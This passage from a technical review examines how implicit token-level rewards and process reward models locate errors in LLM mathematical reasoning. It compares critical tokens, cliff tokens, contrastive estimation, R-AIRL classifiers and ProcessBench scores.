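Lin and colleagues sorted the critical tokens by word class. Each column below adds up to 100 solutions.

| Class of the critical token | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | 32 | 25 |
| Operators, such as + and × | 13 | 31 |
| Content words | 22 | 16 |
| Function words | 18 | 23 |
| Punctuation marks | 15 | 5 |

Numbers and operators account for 45 of the critical tokens in GSM8K and 56 in MATH. Function words and punctuation marks account for 33 in GSM8K and 28 in MATH. A researcher who treated all reward on function words and punctuation as reward for style would therefore misclassify about three in ten critical tokens.

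A small word could decide a solution. "The price fell to $20" and "the price fell by $20" lead to different calculations. In the overtime problem, a solution might begin "Eliza earns $10 an hour for 45 hours". A full stop there leaves out the higher overtime rate, while a comma lets the sentence go on to add the extra $2 for each of the five overtime hours, for the correct total of $460. The comma is classed as a surface marker, but here it changes the content of the step.

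Some of the critical commas may have no effect on the solution and be labelled critical partly by chance. If the chance of success declines gradually, from 4% to 3% to 2%, luck partly determines which token is the first with no successes in 64 rollouts, and that token could easily be a comma. The probability the model gave the comma would help to identify these cases. A comma that the model was nearly certain to write cannot have caused a large fall in the chance of success, but the choice of a comma did matter if the model might well have written something else and the alternatives often succeeded. The counts by word class don't separate these cases. They also don't show whether any class is over-represented, which would require its share of all tokens.

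We therefore need a second measurement before calling a large implicit reward on a "So" or a comma superficial. The most direct one is to replace the token, let the reference model continue from there, and see whether the success rate changes.

### Sharp drops before the last chance is gone

The rollout definition finds the point where the chance of success reaches zero, but most of that chance may have been lost earlier. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) look for sharp drops instead. They also use 64 rollouts at every token, but they call a token a cliff token when the success rate falls by more than 10 percentage points plus a margin for sampling error. In practice, the drop must be at least 18 to 24 points, depending on the success rates involved.

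They applied this to one solution for each of 230 mathematics problems from seven models in the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B factorises 1,092 as 2 × 2 × 7 × 7 × 13, with a 7 in place of a 3. The success rate falls sharply at the wrong 7, so the cliff token is also the visible error. In another, Qwen3-4B's success rate on a competition problem falls from 69% to 34% at one token and later from 44% to 16% at another. The arithmetic mistake, a wrong value of 443, is at neither token. The model then writes "But wait", corrects the calculation and gets the right answer.

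For an implicit reward, the difference between the two definitions turns on β, the strength of the penalty in training. Suppose the reference model's chance of success is 90% at first, falls to 30% at one token, and falls from 30% to zero at a later one. Ko and colleagues would flag both tokens, while only the later one is critical in Lin and colleagues' sense. A model that is optimal for correct answers gives them these rewards:

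| β | Fall from 90% to 30% | Fall from 30% to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.055 | −0.940 |
| 1 | −0.519 | −0.416 |
| Very large | −0.6 | −0.3 |

With a weak penalty, nearly all the negative reward falls on the critical token, but a stronger penalty shifts more of it to the earlier, larger drop. So neither definition is the correct target for every implicit reward, and researchers comparing log ratios with rollouts should convert the rollout success rates into soft values at the β used in training.

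Ko and colleagues compared cliff tokens with critical tokens by deleting each from failed solutions and resampling from that point. Deleting the first cliff token gave a higher success rate than deleting the critical token in 18 of 19 combinations of model and benchmark. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM1K, a newer set of grade-school problems, the rates were 43.4% and 11.5%. Ko and colleagues conclude that cliff tokens mark an earlier trigger, while critical tokens mark the point where failure has become persistent.

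The definitions partly determine the result of this comparison, because the success rate before a cliff token must be at least 18%, while critical tokens have no such requirement. Solutions without the relevant kind of token also counted as zero, so the figures reflect both how often each kind occurs and how much removing it helps.

A fairer test uses new rollouts to compare resampling just before the cliff token with resampling just after it. For Llama-3.1-8B's failed GSM1K solutions, the success rate was 60% without the cliff token and 23% with it, a convincing difference. For Qwen3-4B on the same problems, the rates were 38% and 36%. The Qwen3-4B comparison included only four solutions, but each must have shown a drop of at least 18 points in the original rollouts, and on average nearly all of that drop disappeared when Ko and colleagues sampled again.

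Chance can produce drops of this kind. When the true success rate is steady at 50%, roughly one token in 350 crosses the threshold by luck, and solutions to competition problems can run to thousands of tokens. Ko and colleagues' classification suggests that this happened often. They call a cliff deterministic if the model gave the token a probability above 99%. Deterministic cliffs make up 47.9% of all cliffs in Qwen3-8B, 22.0% in Llama-3.1-8B and 9.0% in Llama-3.2-1B. By the averaging argument above, such a token can lower the chance of success by at most one percentage point, so an apparent drop of 18 points or more must come from sampling noise or from a difference between how they measured the probabilities and how they ran the rollouts.

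Ko and colleagues instead interpret these cliffs as failures toward which the model has a strong bias. When they trained models with a version of DPO that acts only on cliff tokens, the average probability of deterministic cliff tokens on new problems changed by at most 0.06 percentage points, which they attribute to the difficulty of overcoming near-certainty. If a token's probability falls from 99.5% to 99.44%, its log ratio is −0.0006, so its implicit reward is almost zero. That reward misses an important failure if their interpretation is right, but it is correct if the drop at the cliff was never real.

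The evidence is stronger for cliff tokens that were not the model's first choice. Qwen3-8B had 17 of these, and replacing the token with the model's first choice raised the success rate in 15 cases. In those cases, the model had ranked a better token first, but random sampling picked a different one. The average probability of this kind of cliff token also fell further in training, by up to 2.72 percentage points, a change that the log ratio can reflect.

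### Estimating critical tokens from two models

Rollouts take a lot of computation. The amount grows with the square of a solution's length, and Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors for 1,610 solutions. Lin and colleagues therefore proposed contrastive estimation, which needs no rollouts once two models have been trained. This method is closely related to the implicit token reward.

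They sampled 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by final answer. One copy of the model, the positive model, trained on one correct solution per problem. Another copy, the negative model, trained on half of the wrong solutions, so that it would see many kinds of error. Each token of a failed solution then receives a score s:

log s = (1 + α) · log p − α · log q − log Z

Here p is the token's probability under the positive model and q is its probability under the negative model. The constant α sets the weight of the contrast. Lin and colleagues write it as β and set it to 1, but it is unrelated to the penalty in training. Z makes the scores of all possible tokens at one position sum to one. A low score is meant to indicate a critical token, one that is unlikely in correct solutions and likely in wrong ones.

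The formula becomes easier to interpret after a small rearrangement:

log s = log p + α · log(p / q) − log Z

The first term is the token's plain log probability under the positive model, so the score can be low for a harmless but unusual word. The middle term is an implicit token reward whose reference model was trained on wrong solutions.

As an invented example, suppose a solution reaches a point with two options, and the positive model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.2 while the negative model gives it 0.7. With α = 1, the wrong option has a log ratio of −1.253 and a score of 0.026. Elsewhere, the solution uses a correct but rare wording. Both models give it a probability of 0.02 and agree about every alternative, so its log ratio is zero and its score is 0.02. Searching for the lowest score would therefore find the rare wording instead of the mistake, which has the lowest log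 ratio.

The score can also reflect differences in style between right and wrong solutions, as with any reference model trained on wrong solutions. The sampling probably adds to these differences, because problems that the model usually fails supply more of the wrong solutions, so the negative model is trained on more text about hard problems.

Lin and colleagues write that the tokens found in this way align well with the results of forced decoding. For the match with the rollout-defined critical tokens, however, they offer an illustration and no count of how often the lowest score falls on the critical token. They also ran an indirect test. For each of three models they took 100 failed GSM8K solutions, found the token with the lowest score, and sampled 64 completions with that token in place and 64 with an alternative. These are the shares of completions that reached the right answer:

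| Model | Lowest-scoring token kept | Token replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 15.94% | 39.19% |
| DeepSeek-math-7B | 19.99% | 35.11% |
| Llama-3-70B | 27.08% | 39.28% |

Replacing the token raises the success rate by 12 to 23 percentage points across the three models. The scores evidently carry information about where solutions fail, but measuring how much would require a comparison with random tokens.

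The middle column is also a check on the agreement. If the lowest-scoring tokens had all been critical tokens in the rollout sense, the success rate with the token in place would have been close to zero. It was 16% to 27%, so in many solutions the lowest score fell on another token. Most of these tokens must have come before the critical one, since the success rate stays below 5% after it. In this respect, contrastive estimation may behave more like a search for cliff tokens, where the chance of success drops but the model can still recover.

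Lin and colleagues then use the scores as token weights in cDPO, a variant of DPO that improved accuracy on both sets of problems. This improvement does not show where the low scores fall, because a weighting can help training without picking out the critical token.

### Critical tokens in correct solutions

Critical tokens need a different definition in correct solutions, which have no point of failure. Ruan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning*, call a token in a correct solution critical if every plausible alternative leads to a wrong answer. They have a model solve GSM8K training problems by always choosing its most likely token, and keep the correct solutions. At each position, they substitute the model's second choice, let the model continue as before, and check the answer, then do the same with its third choice.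 The original token is critical if both answers are wrong.

By this definition, between 6.7% and 11.6% of the tokens are critical, depending on the model. Ruan and colleagues then fine-tuned five models on these tokens alone and compared them with models trained by ordinary SFT on all tokens of the same solutions. Training on only the critical tokens gave all five models higher average accuracy over eleven mathematics benchmarks. The gain over ordinary SFT was largest for Qwen2.5-7B (59.2% compared with 52.8%) and smallest for Llama-3.1-8B (39.2% compared with 38.7%).

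Part of this gain may come from training on fewer tokens. When Ruan and colleagues selected the same number of tokens by the model's uncertainty, or by how much attention the model gave them, Qwen2.5-7B reached 55.4% with either method. Selecting tokens with the substitution test raised accuracy by nearly four more points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the uncertainty and attention methods both did worse than ordinary SFT.

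The critical tokens in these correct solutions are mostly numbers: over 80% in Qwen2.5-7B, over 70% in OLMo2-7B and over 50% in Llama-3.1-8B. Words come second, at about 9%, 15% and 25% respectively. Among the non-critical tokens, words are the largest class in all three models, at more than 45%. Numbers made up a much smaller share of the critical tokens in Lin and colleagues' failed solutions, between a quarter and a third.

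The definitions explain much of the difference. After "40 × 10 =", the model's second and third choices are wrong numbers, and a model that continues from a wrong number seldom recovers, so the right number counts as critical. "Therefore" usually doesn't, because another word would work just as well. The words that do count as critical still seem to matter. When Ruan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on numbers alone, its accuracy fell far below that of ordinary SFT. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on all numbers gave a result between ordinary SFT and training on all critical tokens.

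A token can be indispensable in this sense and still receive almost no implicit reward. The substitution test measures what would happen if the model wrote a different token, however unlikely that is. The log ratio, however, has a ceiling, which is low for tokens that already had a high probability under the reference model. In Qwen2.5-7B, critical tokens have an average probability of 0.905, and a token with exactly that probability can gain at most 0.100, even if training raises its probability to 1.

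The other tokens in those solutions have an average probability of 0.904, so the model's confidence does not indicate which tokens are critical. The same is true of Llama-3.1-8B, which averages 0.525 on critical tokens and 0.532 on the others. OLMo2-7B assigns slightly higher probabilities to critical tokens, averaging 0.697 compared with 0.631 for the others.

Ruan and colleagues also tried to identify critical tokens by comparing two models. For problems that Qwen2.5-7B had failed at first and then solved through random sampling, they subtracted each token's probability under the original model from its probability under the model trained on critical tokens. They treated the 15% of tokens with the largest increase as critical. This measure resembles an implicit reward but ranks tokens differently, because it subtracts probabilities instead of their logarithms. A rise from 0.01 to 0.04 gives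 a difference of 0.03 and a log ratio of 1.386, while a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 gives a difference of 0.2 and a log ratio of 0.336. Subtracting probabilities therefore favours tokens that were already fairly likely over rare wordings.

Adding these solutions to the training data raised average accuracy from 59.2% to 59.9%. Ruan and colleagues judge the selection by this result. They do not run the substitution test on the same solutions, which would have shown how many of the selected tokens were indispensable.

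## Finding the first wrong step: planted and labelled errors

Accuracy after further training is only indirect evidence of where a reward falls. A more direct test is to check whether the reward drops at the first mistake in solutions where that mistake is known. Some researchers plant the mistake by altering a correct solution. Others use models' own mistakes, labelled by annotators. Published scores are much higher for planted mistakes, but the two sets of scores come from different scoring models and measures.

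### A classifier's log odds as a token reward

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025, revised May 2026) planted the mistakes in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, reasoning adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (R-AIRL), looks for a reward that explains expert solutions, as the theory behind SFT does, but trains a separate classifier to find one.

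The classifier is a language model with a new output layer. At each token it gives D, its estimate of the probability that the text so far belongs to a positive set of solutions, which includes the expert ones, and not to a negative set. The token's reward is the log odds:

token reward = log D − log(1 − D)

A second language model, the policy, writes solutions and trains on this reward. The classifier and the policy take turns to update.

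Log odds are closely related to a likelihood ratio. If the classifier is perfect and sees both sets equally often, Bayes' rule gives

log( D / (1 − D) ) = log( p₊(text so far) / p₋(text so far) )

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities of the text among positive and negative solutions. (R-AIRL also weights solutions by length, which changes this slightly.) The text so far includes every token up to the current one, so the log odds are a running total. Subtracting the log odds at the previous token leaves the contribution of the current one:

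log( p₊(token given the text so far) / p₋(token given the text so far) )

This is the implicit token reward, with β = 1, when the model fits the positive solutions perfectly and the reference model fits the negative ones. For example, if D falls from 0.9 to 0.3 at some token, the odds fall from 9 to 3/7. The token is 21 times as likely at that point in a negative solution as in a positive one, and its log ratio is −3.04.

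A real classifier satisfies this relation only approximately, and some constraints on a pair of language models do not apply to it. Next-token probabilities must sum to one, so a tuned model cannot make every continuation less likely than its reference model does. A classifier can lower its log odds whatever token comes next, and its positive rewards have no upper limit. Razin and colleagues would call it an explicit reward model. The R-AIRL results therefore show what such a ratio can identify when a network learns it directly, but they are only indirect evidence about the ratio between a fine-tuned model and its base.

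### One wrong operator or number

Fanconi and colleagues took GSM8K solutions in which a demonstration-tuned Qwen2.5-7B had reached the right answer. In each solution, they changed one operator or number in the reasoning and kept the final answer. They then computed the reward at every token and predicted that the error was at the token where the reward dropped most from the previous token. If the classifier were perfect, this would be the token with the lowest log ratio between positive and negative solutions. A prediction counted as correct if it was within one token of the change, or within seven under a looser standard.

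The dense version of the classifier learns from every token. The interval version learns only from every fifteenth token, and each of its scores covers a block of fifteen, so the two standards give the same result for it. The table shows the hit rates and the reported gains in percentage points. Subtracting the gain from the hit rate gives the chance level.

| Classifier | Dense, within one token | Dense, within seven tokens | Interval |
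|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6% (chance 11.4%, gain 36.2) | 54.9% (chance 31.3%, gain 23.6) | 65.5% (chance 52.3%, gain 13.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8% (chance 12.1%, gain 53.7) | 80.6% (chance 33.1%, gain 47.5) | 86.1% (chance 56.0%, gain 30.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0% (chance 11.7%, gain 50.3) | 70.3% (chance 31.8%, gain 38.5) | 78.9% (chance 52.9%, gain 26.0) |

The paper's abstract reports the 86.1% figure, but more than half of the interval version's predictions would be hits by chance. For all three models, the gain is smallest with the interval version and largest under the strictest standard. The most impressive result is 65.8% within one token, for Llama-3.1-8B.

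Fanconi and colleagues call the baseline "empirical chance" and do not explain how they computed it. In a solution of 100 tokens, a uniformly random guess would land within one token of the change about 3% of the time and within seven tokens about 14% of the time. The reported baseline rates are much higher, and they rise less than threefold when the window widens from one token to seven, compared with nearly fivefold for a uniform guess. The baseline is therefore probably better than a uniform guess, which would make the reported gains conservative.

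When the dense Qwen2.5-7B classifier misses the change, it misses by a wide margin. In 45% of its solutions, the sharpest fall is more than seven tokens away. Widening the window from one token to seven raises its hit rate by only 7.3 points, while the rate expected by chance rises by 19.9. Identifying those distant tokens would help, since a large fall at a connective or an answer phrase would suggest that the classifier is responding to style.

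The main weakness of the test is that the classifier was trained on the same kinds of errors. According to the appendix, the GSM8K training data include negatively labelled solutions with flipped operators, numbers shifted by small random amounts, or the final answer swapped with an earlier number. The test also uses operator swaps and corrupted numbers.

This kind of training teaches the classifier to produce the fall that the test measures. Suppose the training data contain a correct solution, labelled positive, and a copy with one altered number, labelled negative. The texts are identical up to the alteration, so the best estimate before that point is D = 0.5 and the log odds are zero. At the altered number, the log odds should fall steeply. High hit rates show that the classifier recognises this kind of alteration in other solutions, but they don't show that it recognises other kinds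 of mistakes.

Fanconi and colleagues did not check how often the altered token was the one with the lowest plain log probability, so this test lacks the same control as the coloured figures. They did compare log probability with the dense reward for choosing among 16 finished solutions by a demonstration-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. On GSM8K, log probability raised accuracy by 0.8 points over a random choice, and the dense reward raised it by 11.1. On MMLU-Pro, a set of harder questions from many subjects, log probability raised it by 2.6 points and the dense reward by 0.5. The classifier can thus carry information that log probability lacks, but not on every task, and log probability should do best on altered tokens.

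### Keeping the expert's style out of the reward

Fanconi and colleagues warn that a classifier learns to recognise style instead of good reasoning if the two sets are built in the simplest way, with all expert text labelled positive and all of the policy's text labelled negative. For example, if the expert writes short sentences and the policy writes long ones, the classifier can tell them apart by sentence length alone.

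Fanconi and colleagues address this by including both expert and policy text in the positive and negative sets. They label a policy solution positive if its final answer agrees with the expert's and negative if it doesn't. They also add corrupted copies of expert solutions to the negative set, so the expert's style no longer guarantees a positive label. They acknowledge that these labels are weak, since a solution can reach the expert's answer through faulty steps.

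They tested the remedy with Qwen2.5-3B and the interval version on GSM8K. With the simple split, the correlation between a solution's reward and its correctness was 0.18. Labelling by answer agreement raised it to 0.47, and adding the corruptions raised it to 0.54. With all the corruptions, the correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The probability that a right solution outscored a wrong one rose from 62% with the simple split to 77% with answer agreement, and to 85% when the corruptions were added.

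The warning also applies to demonstration-tuned models. When the reference model is the base model, the log ratio compares a token's probability in the expert's text with its probability in the base model's text. This is the simple split with the base model as the policy. The correlation of 0.18 therefore roughly indicates how much such a ratio reflects correctness, although R-AIRL's policy, unlike a base model, changes during training.

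The remedy also uses information that is absent from SFT. On GSM8K, checking each answer against the expert's amounts to labelling every solution the policy writes as right or wrong. Fanconi and colleagues describe their method as learning from demonstrations alone, which is accurate in that no separate program supplies the correct answers. But a model fine-tuned on demonstrations is not trained on any wrong solutions, so we can't assume R-AIRL's hit rates apply to it.

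Fanconi and colleagues state that SFT cannot provide a reward for locating errors, but Li and colleagues prove that SFT does yield a reward for every token. An experiment could test how well that reward locates errors by computing the log ratio between the SFT model and its base model on the same corrupted solutions and counting how often it identifies the error. The R-AIRL experiments do not include this comparison.

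### Dense rewards and the policies they train

A reward that locates errors can still be poor for training. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the policy trained on dense rewards solved 38.4% of new problems, compared with 70.1% for ordinary SFT and 85.8% for the policy trained on sparse rewards, where the classifier scores only the last token. With Llama-3.1-8B, dense rewards gave 64.6% and sparse rewards 80.6%. With Qwen3-4B, the results were close, at 89.6% for dense and 90.4% for sparse. The sparse version was the best R-AIRL variant in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset.

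Fanconi and colleagues attribute the problem to classifier errors. With dense rewards, each misjudged token adds noise to the policy's training, and the reward sometimes keeps rising without a gain in accuracy.

However, the location of the rewards within a solution did not affect the policy. R-AIRL averages the token rewards over a solution, compares that average with the averages of other solutions to the same problem, and applies the result equally to every token. A sharp fall in reward at a wrong number therefore lowers the grade of the whole solution without penalizing that number more than any other token. The dense and sparse versions differ only in how they grade solutions, so comparing them does not show whether penalties aimed at single tokens would have trained a better policy.

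The averaging may be part of the problem. Log odds are a running total, so averaging them over all positions gives early tokens more weight than late ones. The first token contributes to the total at every position, a token halfway through contributes at only half of them, and the final answer contributes at very few. The sparse version uses the total at the end, which counts every token once. A dense classifier could therefore locate a late mistake correctly and still give the solution a good average.

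### Step scores from summed log ratios

Yuan and colleagues call their log-ratio scorer an implicit process reward model, meaning a model that grades the steps of a solution. A step's reward is β times the sum of its tokens' log ratios. In one version of the training, a logistic function converts the sum over the whole solution into a predicted probability that the answer is right, and training moves this prediction towards the label marking the answer as right or wrong.

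PRIME, which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these rewards in reinforcement learning. According to an updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the reward model gives a reward to every token in each new batch of the policy's solutions, with only the outcomes as supervision. Cui and colleagues also released two 7-billion-parameter scorers, EurusPRM-Stage1 and EurusPRM-Stage2, which use Yuan and colleagues' approach.

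Yuan and colleagues were surprised to find that extra training on Math-Shepherd's step labels did not make their scorers better at choosing among finished solutions. Choosing a solution doesn't require finding its first mistake, so this result doesn't show that outcome labels already teach a model everything about steps.

### Scores on human-labelled mistakes

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether a scorer can identify the first wrong step in a human-labelled solution, or report that every step is correct. If the scorer outputs numbers, the first step that scores below a threshold counts as its answer. The benchmark reports accuracy separately for solutions with and without a mistake, along with an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. A scorer that never finds a mistake gets an F1 of zero, as does one that flags a step in every correct solution.

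In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) ran EurusPRM on this benchmark alongside scorers trained on explicit step labels. The table gives F1 scores for scorers with about 7 billion parameters. The last column averages the scores over the four problem sets, which range from grade-school to olympiad level.

| Scorer | Source of training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
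|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EurusPRM-Stage1 | Outcomes, through log ratios | 44.3 | 35.6 | 21.7 | 23.1 | 31.2 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | Outcomes, through log ratios | 47.3 | 35.7 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 31.3 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Rollouts from each step | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Human step labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Rollouts that a language-model judge confirms | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 73.5 |

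EurusPRM scores about the same as Math-Shepherd and far below the scorers that learned from people or from a judge. A scorer that randomly declares a fixed share of solutions correct and picks a random step as the first error in the rest can reach an F1 of at most 11.5% when every solution has ten steps, and 19.1% when every solution has five. On the hardest problems, those in OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, EurusPRM scores 21% to 23%, which is above both figures but not by much if the solutions are short.

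EurusPRM-Stage2 performs poorly mainly because it flags errors in correct solutions. On GSM8K, it finds the first wrong step in 51.2% of flawed solutions, close to the 53.1% for the scorer trained on human labels. But it accepts only 44.0% of correct solutions as error-free, while the human-label scorer accepts 95.3%. On OlympiadBench, EurusPRM-Stage2 accepts only 18.0% of correct solutions. Math-Shepherd's scorer accepts 91.7% of correct solutions on GSM8K but finds the first wrong step in only 32.4% of flawed ones.

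Summing rewards over a step may contribute to the false alarms. Rafailov and colleagues showed that log ratios are negative on average on text that resembles the reference model's own, and many small negative rewards add up in a long step. With an average of −0.01 per token, a harmless step of 100 tokens totals −1. The problem gets worse if the threshold was chosen on easier problems, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual procedure as choosing the threshold with the best F1 on GSM8K. This can't be the full explanation, though, because EurusPRM rejects over half of the correct solutions even on GSM8K.

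Another part of the shortfall arises because critical tokens don't always match the errors that annotators mark. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a process reward model, which evaluates whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed.

One of their experiments shows roughly how much this matters. They trained three explicit scorers from the same base model, one on labels from rollouts, one on labels from a language-model judge and one on labels from people. The rollout and judge labels covered the same 860,000 solutions, and the human labels covered about 264,000. They had each scorer choose among eight candidate solutions.

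| Source of step labels | Accuracy when choosing among eight solutions | Average F1 on first wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the scorers in opposite orders, although the differences in the middle column are small. Yuan and colleagues' result on extra step labels is therefore weak evidence about locating mistakes, especially since Math-Shepherd's labels come from rollouts. The experiment also suggests a fairer standard for EurusPRM. An explicit scorer trained on a large set of rollouts to estimate the chance of success, a goal similar to EurusPRM's, reaches 40.1. EurusPRM's 31.3 is about nine points below that and 25 points below a scorer trained on human labels.

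The mismatch should be greatest in solutions that contain a wrong step but still reach the right answer. *ProcessBench* has 521 of these. Outcome training labels them as right, so it doesn't directly train a scorer to penalise the wrong step. Averaged over the four problem sets, EurusPRM-Stage2 finds the wrong step in 27.4% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the scorer with human labels and 53.9% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The GSM8K part has seven solutions but counts for a quarter of each average. If every solution counts equally, EurusPRM-Stage2 finds the wrong step in about 21% of them.

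Zhang and colleagues also recorded where the lowest step score falls in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For both EurusPRM models, it falls on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The researchers take this as a sign that the scores reflect outcomes more than the quality of individual steps. Math-Shepherd's scorer and Skywork-PRM-7B also exceed 40%, so the pattern isn't specific to models that compute scores from log ratios.

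The labels are clean enough to predict. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, reached an F1 of 87.9 when Zhang and colleagues asked it to find the first mistake in each solution. *GPRM* (2026) lists the same figure for o1-mini and gives 70.4 for R-PRM-7B-DPO, a trained scorer from 2025.

### Fixing the total leaves the location loose

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weak scores of implicit process reward models to training that constrains only the sum of the log ratios over a finished solution, while error detection uses the individual log ratios. If a wrong solution needs a total of −3, the loss is the same whether the model puts it all on the error or on a phrase near the end that often accompanies wrong answers.

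This is compatible with the proof by Yuan and colleagues that the running total always equals a soft average of the final scores. The proof averages over every completion that the reference model could write. Training would determine where the reward falls if it fixed the scores of all those completions, but in practice it covers only a few solutions per problem, and the scores of the rest can take many values.

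Gao and colleagues therefore train on every prefix, meaning the solution up to each token. They average the log ratios over the prefix's tokens and push that average up if the full solution ends correctly and down if it does not. Early prefixes of a failed solution may contain no mistake, but over many solutions the model learns how often each kind of beginning leads to success. The resulting implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) is still a ratio between two language models.

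For each base model, all the scorers in the next table were trained on solutions by the same tuned model. The numbers are average F1 scores on *ProcessBench*. Q-RM is an explicit reward model.

| Base model | Implicit process reward model | DPO | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.5 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 31.9 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
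| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 42.4 | 45.3 | 45.6 |

IPVRM beats both older log-ratio methods with every base model, so much of the older methods' weakness must come from their training objective rather than from using log ratios. But the advantage shrinks to about three points with Qwen3-8B, the largest model here. That model may learn reasonable locations from the totals alone, though a single model of that size is weak evidence.

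Gao and colleagues point to a change of format as a further cause. Their training solutions label steps with words such as ASSESS, ADVANCE and VERIFY, while the benchmark's solutions look quite different. When the scorers chose among solutions in their training format, the older methods did about as well as IPVRM with Qwen3-8B (46.7% and 46.8%). This pattern could arise if the scorers relied on the labels to judge steps, or if they graded whole solutions well and steps badly. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it changes both the format and the task.

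They also found that, for all the implicit models, summing the log ratios over the current step alone gave higher F1 scores than using the running total from the start of the solution. That fits the theory, in which a step's reward is the change it causes. A running total stays low after a mistake, and it can stay high through one if the earlier steps were good. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* applies the same idea to explicit reward models, judging each step by the change in score from the end of the previous step to the end of the current one.

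Giving more weight to early prefixes in IPVRM's training raised error-detection scores from 39.1 to 40.1 with Qwen3-0.6B and from 34.0 to 35.3 with Llama-3.2-1B. Giving more weight to late prefixes improved the choice among finished solutions instead. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the best training differed between the two tasks.

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports that a scorer trained on pseudo-labels for steps got a very low F1 on first mistakes, and that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, did best overall. The paper concludes that such supervision remains particularly important for this benchmark.

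### Why planted mistakes may be easier

R-AIRL's hit rates and EurusPRM's F1 scores are not directly comparable. Every solution in the R-AIRL test contains exactly one mistake, and the classifier only has to locate it, so large falls in reward on correct solutions would not lower its hit rate. On *ProcessBench*, a scorer must also recognise when a solution has no mistake, which is where EurusPRM does worst. A fairer comparison would also run R-AIRL's classifier on the unaltered solutions and count how often the sharpest fall in reward was as large as those at real mistakes.

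Planted changes also tend to contradict the text around them. Fanconi and colleagues alter one token and leave the rest, so the overtime calculation from the earlier example would become 5 × 2.2 × 10 = 60. A scorer could find that mistake by checking the arithmetic, without seeing the question. If a model had used 2.2 by mistake, it would have written 110 and every later line would be consistent with that, so a scorer would have to compare the calculation with the problem to find the error.

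The likelihood ratio itself makes planted mistakes easier to detect than a model's own. Suppose a model makes a particular slip in 40% of its wrong solutions and in 5% of its right ones, where it later corrects itself. The log odds that the solution is right then fall by log 8, or 2.08, at the slip. A random change to a number appears almost only in the negative set, so the log odds can fall there by a practically unlimited amount. The advantage is less certain for a log ratio between two language models, because neither may have learned anything specific about a token to which both assign almost no probability.

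Natural solutions can also skip a step or misread the question, as well as contain wrong operators or numbers. Fanconi and colleagues show natural mistakes only as individual coloured examples. In one, the reward falls sharply at "12 - 2/3(12) = 4". The arithmetic is correct, so the mistake must lie in choosing this calculation for this problem. The classifier may therefore have learned to spot more than incorrect equations, and a count over many natural mistakes would show whether it has.

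The planted mistakes in *PRMBench* (2025) are subtler, since an altered step can be fluent and plausible, unlike a randomly shifted number. The benchmark contains 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels, an average of about 13 steps each. According to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), language models wrote the altered steps and people then checked them. But the same scorer's results on PRMBench and *ProcessBench* would differ for reasons other than the origin of the mistakes, because PRMBench also tests for faults such as redundant steps.

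Training and test data can also overlap, because the benchmark's solutions derive from PRM800K, the human-labelled set that many scorers train on. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes all scorers trained on PRM800K from its comparison for this reason. A similar overlap could affect R-AIRL's test. To check, one could train the classifier with flipped operators only and test it on altered numbers, then do the reverse. If the hit rates held up, the reward would be responding to something more general than the particular edits it had seen.

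## Which tokens shift after reinforcement learning and after imitation

Tests on known mistakes show whether the reward drops at one particular token, but not where the rest of the reward falls. Researchers can find this out by comparing a model before and after training at every position of many solutions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Meng, Huang and colleagues from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, makes this comparison for several models trained with RLVR and one tuned on demonstrations.

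Meng and colleagues compare their main base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it trained with the recipes DAPO and SimpleRL. Both recipes sample a group of solutions to each problem, then raise the probability of those that do better than the group's average and lower the probability of the others. Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school students. Meng and colleagues then ran the base model over the same text and compared its next-token probabilities with the trained model's at every position.

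### A divergence in place of the log ratio

They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence:

JS = ½ Σ π · log(π / m) + ½ Σ π_ref · log(π_ref / m)

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the base model, and m is the average of the two probabilities for a token. The sums run over all possible next tokens. If r = π/π_ref, then π/m = 2r/(1 + r), so the divergence depends on the same ratios as the implicit token reward. But the divergence averages over all these tokens and gives one number for each position.

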